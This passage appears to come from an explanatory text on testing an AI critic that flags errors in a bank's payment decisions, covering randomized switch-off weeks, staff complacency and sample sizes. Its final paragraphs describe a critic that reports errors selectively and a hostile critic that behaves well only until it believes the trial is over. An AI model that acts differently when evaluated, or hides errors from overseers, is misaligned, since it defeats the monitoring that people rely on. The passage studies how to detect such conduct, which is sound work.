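The simplest test is to let the critic read a random half of each day's payments. This can exaggerate the benefit if staff have stopped doing their own checks. Suppose the program makes 80 errors in every 5,000 payments. Before the bank introduced the critic, staff caught 30 of these and left 50, but now they catch none. At the rates from the earlier example, about 32 errors per 5,000 payments remain in the half the critic reads, compared with 80 in the other half. The critic therefore appears to prevent about 48 errors per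 5,000 payments, but the number remaining has fallen by only about 18 since before the bank introduced it.

Testers could avoid much of this problem by switching the critic off for whole weeks, chosen at random, and telling the staff when it is off, provided that the staff went back to their old checks in those weeks. Results from the weeks with the critic would then include any harm from careless checking and any time reviewers lost to false flags.

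The bank must investigate many payments to detect the critic's effect on errors. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments without the critic and 48 with it. If it investigates 1,000 payments from each group, it will find about 10 errors without the critic and 5 with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The bank can do fewer investigations by checking only the decisions that the critic's flags reversed, about 92 a day in the earlier example. A thorough investigation should find that about 72 of these reversals corrected an error and 20 created one. But this method doesn't measure the critic's effect on the staff, and the investigators must be more accurate than the adjudicator or they will repeat its mistakes.

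A critic that reports errors selectively can still pass. The critic that flagged wrong loan refusals only in Ashby would rightly get credit for halving the bank's errors, and the overall figures would not show that it had ignored the ones in Benton.

A hostile critic could also be helpful only until it thought the trial was over. The bank could therefore keep switching the critic off in randomly chosen weeks for as long as it uses it. A later change in behaviour would then show up in the comparison if it caused enough errors, but probably not if it caused a single very costly one.
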